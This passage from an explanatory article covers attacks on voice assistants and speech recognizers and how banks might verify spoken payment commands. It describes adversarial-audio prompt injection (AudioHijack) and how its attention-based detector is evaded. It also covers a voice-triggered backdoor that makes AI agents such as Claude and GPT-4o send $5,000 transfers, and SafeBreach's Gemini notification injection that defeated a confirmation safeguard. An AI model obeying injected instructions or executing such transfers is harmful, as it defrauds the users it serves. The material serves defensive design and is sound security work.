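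The researchers attribute this partly to the model's overconfidence in the altered audio. If there are two possible replies and the attacker's is ahead by 10 in raw score, its probability is 0.99995. Hiding part of the recording might reduce the lead to 9, but the probability would still be 0.99988. A genuine reply with a lead of 2 would drop from 0.88 to 0.73 if it lost the same amount. The attacked recording would then look more stable than the genuine one, and the detector would give the wrong result.

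The researchers don't report the probabilities of the hijacked replies, but the attacks' success rates also suggest high confidence. The models chose tokens partly at random, with likelier tokens chosen more often, but the exact target text still appeared in an average of 89% to 95% of replies for goals other than tool misuse. If a ten-token phrase has a probability of 0.9, its confidence, measured as the geometric mean of its token probabilities, is about 0.99.

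The true figures may be lower, because default settings often favor the most probable tokens. But when the researchers made Voxtral-Mini choose tokens much more randomly than usual, attacks other than tool misuse still succeeded more than 60% of the time. A bank that accepted any reply above a fixed confidence threshold would probably have accepted many of the hijacked ones.

The most successful defense was a simple classifier trained on the model's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier part of the input contributes when the model produces a token. AudioHijack is designed to shift attention from the user's request to the recording, so the classifier uses the difference between the weights on each. Of the clips it flagged, 98% were attacks (its precision), and it caught 93% of all attacks (its recall).

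They then tried to evade this check by reducing the attack's pull on the model's attention. The detector's precision fell to 0.90 and its recall to 0.69, while the attack's success rate dropped by no more than 10 percentage points. The detector missed nearly a third of the attacks once the attacker expected it. Many detectors for ordinary recognizers failed in the same way. A bank that rents a model from another company may not be able to use this defense, because it usually can't see the attention weights.

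The voice-separation defense that Liu and colleagues proposed raised false alarms on at most 1.5% of genuine requests when the background noise came from a street, bus, park or station. The rate was 14% with cafeteria noise and 35% with meeting noise.

### When a trusted voice produces a false transcript

A chained pipeline keeps a transcript that people and programs can inspect, but this helps only if the recognizer can be trusted. An attacker who has tampered with the recognizer can make it produce a false transcript from ordinary speech.

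*You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when a certain trigger is present. Earlier audio backdoors mostly needed an added sound or an altered voice as the trigger, but this one responds to a particular person's natural voice. The attacker must be able to tamper with the model during training, for example as an insider at the company that supplies it. After that, the attacker only has to wait for the person to speak.

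In the main experiments, the target was the actor Judi Dench. The researchers trained the recognizers on two minutes of her real speech and 18 minutes of cloned speech, then tested them on real recordings from other sessions. The tampered medium-sized Whisper model replaced the speech with a fixed phrase in 90.2% of her clips and 1.7% of other people's. For Parakeet, a recognizer from Nvidia, the figures were 97.0% and 0%. With four other actors as targets, the attack's average success rate on Whisper was between 50% and 68%. Results also varied considerably between training runs.

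A subtler version changed the meaning just by adding or removing a "not", and it worked on 35% of the suitable clips. If a customer said "don't pay Dana fifty dollars", the transcript could then read "pay Dana fifty dollars".

The researchers also trained models to add a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to the transcript of anything Dench said. Whisper did so in 93.2% of clips, and Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, an audio model used here for transcription, did so in 77.4%. The researchers then gave the false transcripts to AI agents with access to a simulated bank. The table shows how often the agents made the transfer when the transcript contained the request.

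| Agent | Transcript from Whisper | Transcript from Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 47.9% | 48.9% |
| GPT-4o | 57.3% | 94.8% |
| Claude Sonnet | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Claude Opus | 82.3% | 76.0% |

These rates leave out clips in which the recognizer did not add the request. If those clips are counted, Opus would have sent the money for about 77% of all clips that went through Whisper (0.932 × 0.823). The rates come from no more than 32 transcripts in each of three training runs, and GPT-4o's results with Whisper varied especially widely. The maximum is 87.5% in the paper's abstract but 94.8% in its detailed results.

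Zorz (2026), in *Say a few words, and a rigged AI asks for $5,000*, notes that the agents received a request that seemed to come directly from the user. Speaker verification would not have helped, because the voice was Dench's, and there was no altered audio for a detector to find. Of the four claims behind a payment command, those about who was speaking and whether she was entitled to pay could be true, but the claim about what she said was false.

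Krčo and colleagues did not measure the recognizer's confidence, so the experiment doesn't show what score the false words would have received. The score would probably have been high, because the attacker trained the recognizer to make the false transcript probable whenever the target spoke. A separate confidence estimator might still detect that the transcript didn't match the audio, unless it were a copy of the tampered model.

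Comparing two recognizers looks more promising against a backdoor than against perturbed audio. Fang and colleagues could make one clip that fooled several recognizers, but a backdoor is in the parameters of one model. A recognizer from an unrelated supplier would probably transcribe what the customer said, and the comparison would reveal the extra $5,000. Krčo and colleagues did not test this defense.

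They did find that further training on clean speech cut the backdoor's success rate in Whisper to at most 2.3%, even when the new data included no speech from the target. A bank that retrains Whisper on its own recordings might therefore remove such a backdoor without knowing it was there, although Nafez and colleagues' retrained models remained vulnerable to perturbed audio. Retraining was less reliable for Qwen, where one round on a set of public speeches reduced the average success rate only from 46.5% to 32.5%.

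## When should a system act on a confident transcript, and what else should it require?

A bank's voice assistant has to rely on a speech recognizer that can be fooled. When the recognizer transcribes "pay Dana fifty dollars" with a confidence score of 0.98, the assistant must send the money, ask for further verification, or refuse. The right choice depends on how much the score lowers the probability of an attack and how much a successful attack would cost.

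### How much a high score changes the odds

Suppose the bank accepts commands that score at least 0.9. Hardly anyone has published pass rates for current products, so the figures in this example are invented. Genuine commands pass 95% of the time. Crude attacks, whose makers ignore the score, pass 20% of the time, and adaptive attacks pass 95% of the time. Bayes' rule gives

odds of an attack after passing = odds before · P(pass | attack) / P(pass | genuine)

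If one command in 100,000 is an attack, the value of the confidence check depends on the kind of attack. Crude attacks pass 20% of the time, compared with 95% for genuine commands, so the risk that a passing command is an attack falls to about 1 in 475,000. Adaptive attacks pass as often as genuine commands, so the risk stays at 1 in 100,000. The threshold also lets through mainly the more capable attackers. If half of all attacks were adaptive, about 83% of those that passed would be adaptive.

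A low score is also weak evidence of an attack. Crude attacks fail the confidence check 80% of the time and genuine commands fail it 5% of the time, so a failure multiplies the odds of a crude attack by 16, which raises the risk to about 1 in 6,250. Almost every command that fails is still genuine, so the bank should ask again rather than lock the account.

Some people are much more likely to be attacked than others. For a wealthy customer with a dishonest house guest, perhaps one payment command in 100 would be an attack. If the attack is adaptive, a high confidence score doesn't change that risk, so each $5,000 transfer the bank accepts has an expected loss of 0.01 × $5,000 = $50. The table gives the same calculation for other actions, counting an unwanted lamp command as a $1 loss.

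| Action | Loss if an attack succeeds | Expected loss at 1 attack in 100,000 | Expected loss at 1 attack in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on a lamp | $1 | $0.00001 | $0.01 |
| Pay Dana $50 | $50 | $0.0005 | $0.50 |
| Transfer $5,000 | $5,000 | $0.05 | $50 |

A further check is worth its cost if

p · L · s > c

where p is the probability that an accepted command is an attack, L is the loss, s is the share of attacks the check would stop, and c is what the check costs an honest customer in time and annoyance. Let c be 10 cents and s be 0.9. For the targeted customer's $5,000 transfer, the check saves $45. For the lamp, it saves less than a cent, so the confidence threshold is enough on its own. The recognizer and the attack are the same in both cases, and the attack passes just as often, but little depends on the lamp.

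For an ordinary customer, the check on a $5,000 transfer saves 4.5 cents, which is less than it costs. This is a weak argument for letting most people transfer large sums on the strength of a good score, because a bank often can't tell which customers are targets. Dropping the other checks would also make attacks more profitable, which could raise the attack rate. The rate would only have to rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 45,000 for the check to pay for itself.

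### Why the threshold is still worth keeping

Ordinary recognition errors are far more common than attacks, and the confidence score is good at detecting them. In an invented but plausible example, a recognizer gets 40 of 1,000 genuine commands wrong, and the threshold accepts 940 of the 960 correct transcripts and 10 of the 40 wrong ones. The share of wrong transcripts among accepted commands falls from 4% to about 1%.

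The assistant asks 50 questions to achieve this, 30 of which prevent a mistake. If it confirmed everything, it would ask 1,000 questions, and customers would soon answer "yes" without listening. A bank that stopped using confidence scores because attackers can raise them would therefore make its service worse for honest customers without making it safer from adaptive attacks. The bank should keep using the confidence threshold to decide whether the assistant heard correctly, and get evidence of permission from another source.

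### Two tests for any further check

A payment depends on four claims: the words were in the audio, a person present said them, that person is entitled to make the payment, and they meant the words as an instruction to make it now. A useful check must support at least one claim that is still in doubt, and it must be one that the attacker's audio could not also pass.

The second test matters because a check that the same audio can satisfy hardly changes the odds. If genuine users complete a spoken confirmation 99% of the time, and attackers who have added a "yes" to their recording complete it 90% of the time, the expected loss on the targeted customer's $5,000 transfer falls only from $50 to about $45. If the bank instead asks for a tap on the customer's phone, which genuine users complete 98% of the time and attackers 1%, the expected loss falls to about 52 cents. These rates are also invented,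 but the difference between them reflects a real difference between the two designs.

### Spoken confirmation

Asking "Pay fifty dollars to Dana?" mainly supports the first claim. A customer who said "fifteen" can correct the amount, and one who was only reading a message aloud can say no. The question works best if it repeats the payee and amount, because a bare "Are you sure?" can easily get a "yes" from someone whose words the assistant misheard.

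An attacker who can play a command can usually also play the "yes" that confirms it, as part of the same recording, as happened in the attack on the Amazon Echo. Confirmation is more useful against attacks like AudioHijack, in which the attacker controls only a shared file.

Google's *Secondary User Verification*, a guide for companies that connect household devices to Google Assistant, treats a yes-or-no question as suitable for convenience and safety. For example, when a user asks to dim a lamp, the assistant asks, "Are you sure?" Google requires such a question before changing the temperature on air conditioners in Japan, but recommends against relying on one for security devices.

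### A genuine "yes" to a question the user never heard

Even a confirmation from the right person can fail. *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), by the security company SafeBreach, describes an attack on the voice assistant in Google's Gemini app for Android. It started with an ordinary text message or chat notification. When the user asked Gemini to read out new notifications, the model processed the attacker's message and treated some of it as instructions.

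After earlier research by SafeBreach, Google had already stopped messages from planting an instruction that would take effect when the user next said something like "yes" or "thanks". Gemini rejected every such attempt by the researcher. However, it would open a window if the user had agreed to its request to do so. SafeBreach inferred that the safeguard compared Gemini's last output with the user's reply to check whether "yes" made sense as permission.

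The attack passed that comparison by making Gemini's output include a question about opening the window in a form the user would either not hear or not understand. The user heard a harmless question, such as whether they were still there, and said "yes". The safeguard matched this answer to the hidden question, and the window opened. In other demonstrations, the phone joined a Zoom meeting and streamed live video, Gemini saved a false name for the user in its long-term memory, and it scheduled a daily task to read the user's recent messages.

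A better recognizer would not have helped, because the user did say "yes". The voice would also have passed speaker verification and a liveness test. Of the four claims, only the last was false, because the user did not know what they were agreeing to.

SafeBreach reported the problem to Google in August 2025, and in November Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier had blocked the attacks. TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* reports that the researchers found no evidence that anyone had used the technique in the real world. SafeBreach showed that the attack was possible but gave no success rate. It doubts that filtering alone will be enough as long as a single language model receives both trusted instructions and outside messages. It also urges developers to track everything the assistant presents to the user,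 including output the user doesn't notice.

A bank should therefore not rely on the language model alone to ask for permission. Ordinary software could take the payee and amount from the actual payment request, read out exactly those details, ask the user to confirm them, and accept only an answer to that question. This would have defeated SafeBreach's trick, but the software would still accept a "yes" from an attacker's loudspeaker.

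### Spoken PINs and one-time codes

A PIN is evidence that the speaker is entitled to act, because a house guest or a radio station shouldn't know it. It is particularly good against attacks on many people at once. In the earlier example, an altered song played in a million homes worked in one home in 10,000, producing 100 payments. If every household had a random four-digit PIN and the song included a single guess, the expected number of payments would fall to 0.01.

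Someone who targets one household has better options, because the customer says the PIN aloud. Amazon's *Add PIN Confirmation to Alexa Skills*, last updated in July 2026, gives an example in which a customer orders a five-dollar ride and confirms the booking, and Alexa then asks for a PIN. Amazon assigns an "authentication confidence level" of 400 to a PIN combined with voice recognition, and a lower level to voice recognition alone. The level describes confidence in who is speaking, which is at least the right thing to measure, but all the evidence still arrives as sound. A hidden phone could record the customer once, and playing the recording later might supply the right PIN in the right voice.

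The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addresses this kind of weakness in its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025). The guidelines cover people who sign in to government information systems over a network, so they don't bind a private bank or a home smart speaker, but they are still a useful standard for judging a design. The chapter *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, in volume SP 800-63B-4, says that passwords, which include PINs, don't resist replay because the user supplies the same secret every time. If a central service checks the password, NIST requires at least eight characters even when the user also needs a second factor. It allows four-digit PINs only for unlocking a key stored on the user's own device.

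A one-time code prevents replay. The bank sends a fresh code to the customer's phone, the customer reads it aloud, and the bank accepts it once. An old recording can't contain the new code, and an attacker using a cloned voice doesn't know it. NIST classes one-time codes as replay-resistant but warns that an impostor can still trick a person into revealing one and pass it on immediately. The malicious app that imitated Alexa could have asked for a code in the same way. NIST also restricts codes sent by text message or phone call, but a bank can avoid that restriction by showing the code in its own app.

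### Speaker verification and liveness checks

Speaker verification checks whose voice it is, which helps establish whether the speaker is entitled to request the action, but a recording or cloned voice may pass. NIST rules it out: "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used." It allows fingerprints and faces only together with a physical device, and users must always have a non-biometric alternative.

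NIST's accuracy standards help explain why ordinary tests aren't enough. Under them, a biometric system must wrongly match no more than one in 10,000 impostors who make no effort to imitate anyone, and should accept fewer than 7% of deliberate imitations. Hong and colleagues' verifier was set to meet the first standard but fell far short of the second when they tested it with cloned voices, although they did little testing through loudspeakers.

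Technology companies have also warned about the limits of identifying people by voice. In 2018, Strom, a member of Amazon's Alexa team, told the technology news site GeekWire that voiceprints "are not safe enough for large, important transactions". Two years later, Google ran a small trial that let people approve purchases through Voice Match, its speaker recognition feature. According to the smart home site GearBrain, Google warned on the setup screen that someone with a similar voice, or a recording, might be able to confirm purchases. Today, Google's *Set up and manage Voice Match for your home or devices* describes the feature as a way to personalize music, calendars and other results, and does not mention approving payments.

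Speaker recognition is still reasonable to use where a mistake would do less harm. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* explains that a household can restrict spoken searches of its camera history to people whose voices the assistant recognizes. That should keep out most guests and children, although a burglar might clone a voice to learn when the house is empty.

A liveness check tests whether the sound comes from a live person or a loudspeaker, so it supports the second claim. Random phrases and spoof detectors are both used for this, but Kassis and Hengartner's altered clips could often have passed both. Even a perfect liveness check would accept the house guest, because the guest is a live person speaking.

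Combining checks helps less if they all use the same audio. Suppose a verifier and a liveness check each accept 10% of attacks. If their errors were independent, only 1% of attacks would pass both. But if the same high-quality clones fool both checks, 10% still pass.

### A tap on a trusted device

A tap on the customer's own phone provides evidence that an attacker can't supply through the microphone, whether with an altered song, ultrasound, a laser or a cloned voice. If the screen shows "Pay Dana $50" and the phone asks for a fingerprint, a match is evidence that somebody is present, is entitled to use the account, and agrees to this payment.

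NIST calls part of this "authentication intent". A process demonstrates it if the person has to respond explicitly to each request, for example by pressing a button or reinserting a security key. The purpose is to stop software from using someone's credentials without their knowledge. NIST notes that a face scan may not be enough, because a phone's front camera is likely to capture the owner's face during ordinary use. In that case the phone must also require an action such as a tap. Apple Pay on recent iPhones, for example, requires the customer to double-click the side button as well as show their face.

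Authentication intent is narrower than the fourth claim. It establishes that somebody meant to prove who they were, which they could do without knowing what they were paying for. The screen therefore has to show the payee and amount, taken from the payment request itself, not from the language model's description of it. Otherwise a tap could have the same problem as the "yes" in SafeBreach's attack.

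People also approve things carelessly. Attackers who have stolen a password sometimes send repeated approval requests until the owner accepts one to make them stop. For this reason, NIST no longer accepts designs where the user compares two codes and taps "approve". The user has to transfer a code from one device to the other, which is harder to do absent-mindedly. A bank could ask a customer to type a number the assistant has just spoken, although this takes longer and an attacker might wait until the customer is making a genuine payment.

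An unlocked phone is weaker evidence than a deliberate approval. NIST requires the check that activates a credential to be separate from unlocking the phone, so an unlocked phone on the counter isn't enough. A device that only proves it is nearby is also weaker evidence. Google suggests in its developer guide that a lock might skip its challenge when a wireless key fob is close to the door. This is convenient for someone carrying shopping bags, but if the fob is on a hook inside the door, the lock would also skip the challenge for a thief shouting through the letterbox.

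### Spending limits, delay and undo

Limits don't support any of the four claims, but they reduce the loss when one is false. Capping spoken payments at $50 cuts the targeted customer's expected loss from $50 to 50 cents per accepted command. The bank must cap the daily total as well, since 100 payments of $50 make $5,000. It also has to stop anyone from raising the cap by voice.

Restricting the payee can help even more. If voice commands can pay only people the customer has already approved in the app, an attacker's song can still send an unwanted $50 to Dana, an approved payee. But it can't send money to an attacker who isn't on the approved list, so such an attacker has little reason to try.

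Delaying a transfer gives the customer time to object. If the bank holds a $5,000 transfer for a day and 80% of customers would notice and cancel a false one, the expected loss falls from $50 to $10. Strom described a similar arrangement for shopping, in which Amazon would message the customer's phone so they could cancel a mistaken order.

The notice needs to reach the customer by a route the attacker doesn't control. SafeBreach's attack could also make Gemini read out invented messages and attribute them to the user's real contacts, so a customer who hears bank alerts only through the assistant might never hear the real notice. Delay is also no use for some actions, such as opening a front door, because what a burglar does inside can't be reversed the way a shop can take back an unwanted delivery.

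### Signed payment mandates

A newer approach is to record the customer's permission in a form that other computers can check. In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, an open standard for purchases made by AI agents. It centers on the mandate, a cryptographically signed record of what the user has authorized.

In the version that Google announced, a purchase with the user present works roughly as follows:

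1. The agent puts together an order with a particular seller, and the order becomes a "cart mandate" that lists the items and the price.
2. A trusted screen on the user's device shows these details.
3. The user approves them, for instance with a fingerprint, and a key on the device signs the mandate.
4. The companies that handle the payment can check the signature against the details.

The signature depends on every character of the record, so it no longer matches if someone changes $50 to $5,000 after the user has signed. An attacker who controls everything the voice agent hears and says still can't produce a valid signature, because the agent doesn't have the key. This removes much of the confused deputy problem, since the payment relies on the user's authority for one purchase and not on the agent's general access to the account.

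However, the signature proves only that the key signed the record. A misled agent could fill the cart with the wrong thing, and a customer in a hurry could approve it without reading. The protection still depends on the screen showing the purchase clearly and the customer checking it before approving.

For purchases made later, when the user is absent, the user signs an "intent mandate" in advance, with conditions such as a maximum price. Adversarial audio matters again here. If a customer has signed permission to pay Dana up to $100 a month on request, an altered song could trigger two payments of $50, but it could not pay anyone else or exceed $100 a month. A standing mandate is in effect a signed spending limit, and a broader one lets an attacker do more.

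### How the checks compare

| Check | What it mainly supports | Could an attacker's audio satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence score | The words were in the audio | Yes |
| Spoken "yes" | The words were right, and partly that the user meant them | Yes, from a recording or from a misled user |
| Spoken PIN | The speaker is entitled | Only if the attacker has overheard or guessed it |
| Spoken one-time code | The speaker is entitled and responding now | Not from an old recording, but an impostor can trick the user |
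| Speaker verification | The voice belongs to the user | Yes, from a recording or a clone |
| Liveness check | A person is speaking | Sometimes |
| Tap on a trusted device that shows the details | A present, entitled person agrees to this action | No |
| Spending or payee limit | None of the claims, but it limits the loss | No, unless users can change the limit by voice |
| Delay with a notice | The user doesn't object | No, if the notice takes another route |
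| Signed mandate | The user's key approved these terms | No, except within a standing mandate |

A command to a lamp requires only what the first row lists. For a $50 payment to a familiar payee, a bank could reasonably rely on a good score, a spoken confirmation that includes the payment details, and a daily limit. For a $5,000 transfer to a new payee, it should require a tap or a signature, and probably a delay.

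### What assistants require now

Amazon and Google already vary their rules by action. Google's developer guide allows a light to turn on without any challenge, but requires a PIN to open a lock, door, garage, gate or window, to disarm an alarm, or to turn off a security camera. Locking requires less verification than unlocking because an attacker who locks the front door usually makes the house more secure.

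Amazon's *Security Testing for Connected Vehicles*, also updated in July 2026, requires an authentication confidence level of at least 400 or a PIN managed by the manufacturer to unlock a car through Alexa. A customer can reach level 400 with a profile PIN or a one-time code, provided Alexa has learned their voice. After three wrong attempts at the manufacturer's PIN, even the correct PIN must stop working until the owner resets it. For other requests, developers can choose how much authentication to require.

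Alexa similarly can't unlock a house door until the owner turns on the feature in the Alexa app, according to Amazon's documentation for lock makers. The lock manufacturer Schlage says that to turn it on, the owner must enter their account password and set a four-digit PIN, which they then have to speak before the door opens. This setup doesn't rely on audio, but every later unlocking depends on a PIN that people nearby can overhear.

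Shopping has looser requirements, probably because customers can return most goods. Amazon's *Require a Voice Code for Purchases with Alexa* describes an optional four-digit spoken code. Customers can also turn off voice purchasing, according to Amazon's *Turn Alexa Voice Purchasing On or Off*, or restrict it to recognized voices. But Amazon's *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa* notes that the voice restriction doesn't cover digital purchases, such as Kindle books, or Amazon Pay transactions.

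Google's newer assistant goes further than asking for a PIN. Google says in its help pages that the Gemini app can't unlock doors or complete security actions that need a PIN, and that it sends the user to the Google Home app instead. Google describes Gemini's home controls as "for convenience only". On an iPhone, Siri can also ask the owner to unlock the phone before it opens a door. In 2020, the news site 9to5Google described a Google option to authorize smart speaker purchases by responding to a prompt on the phone with a fingerprint or face.

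Rules that depend on the type of device can have gaps. Google requires a PIN for opening windows, but SafeBreach opened one with only a "yes". SafeBreach doesn't explain how its window was connected. If the motor was registered as an ordinary switch, for example, the PIN rule would not have applied.

### What the checks cost people who need their hands free

Many people use voice control because they can't easily use a screen. Tapping a phone takes most customers a moment, but it may be impossible for someone with paralysis and dangerous for someone who is driving. A bank therefore can't use the same value of c in the earlier formula for every customer.

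Users have complained, but there is little systematic evidence. In *Gemini stops ability to unlock locks*, Joe wrote on a Wyze owners' forum that he used to unlock his house by speaking a PIN from his car as he pulled into the driveway. This stopped working after the change to Gemini, and unlocking by location was unreliable. The lock maker Nuki told customers that they could no longer lock or unlock doors by voice through Google, and blamed the switch to Gemini and its inability to handle PINs. In August 2025, a Google forum specialist replying to ElPell in *Gemini can't control devices that require a PIN* suggested opening the garage from a phone or switching a watch back to the older Google Assistant. Google has since announced keyless entry for Google Home, which may help some of these people (Alexander, 2026, *From easier entry to smarter savings, here’s what’s new in Google Home*).

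Inconvenient checks can also lead people to bypass them. A reply in Joe's thread suggested connecting an unused smart plug and setting up a rule that unlocks the door whenever the plug turns on. The assistant treats the plug like a lamp and doesn't require a PIN to turn it on. Anyone whose voice reached the microphone could then unlock the door by asking for the plug to be turned on, a command no designer would think to protect.

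Recognizers may also give lower scores to genuine commands from people whose speech is unusual. If only 60% of one customer's commands pass the 0.9 threshold, instead of 95%, the assistant questions that customer eight times as often. Passing the threshold also becomes slight evidence of an attack, because adaptive attacks that pass 95% of the time now pass more often than the customer's own commands. With a prior risk of 1 in 100, the risk after passing rises to about 1 in 64.

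Many of these users have better alternatives. A wheelchair button or head-operated switch can provide the same deliberate response as a tap. A blind customer can have the banking app read the payee and amount through an earpiece, separately from the voice agent. Someone who can't press anything could hear a one-time code through the earpiece and repeat it aloud, and an old recording wouldn't contain that code. Approved payees, low limits and delays require no movement once the customer has set them up. NIST requires an alternative to every biometric check, and a bank could sensibly do the same for taps, as long as the alternative is more than a confident transcript.
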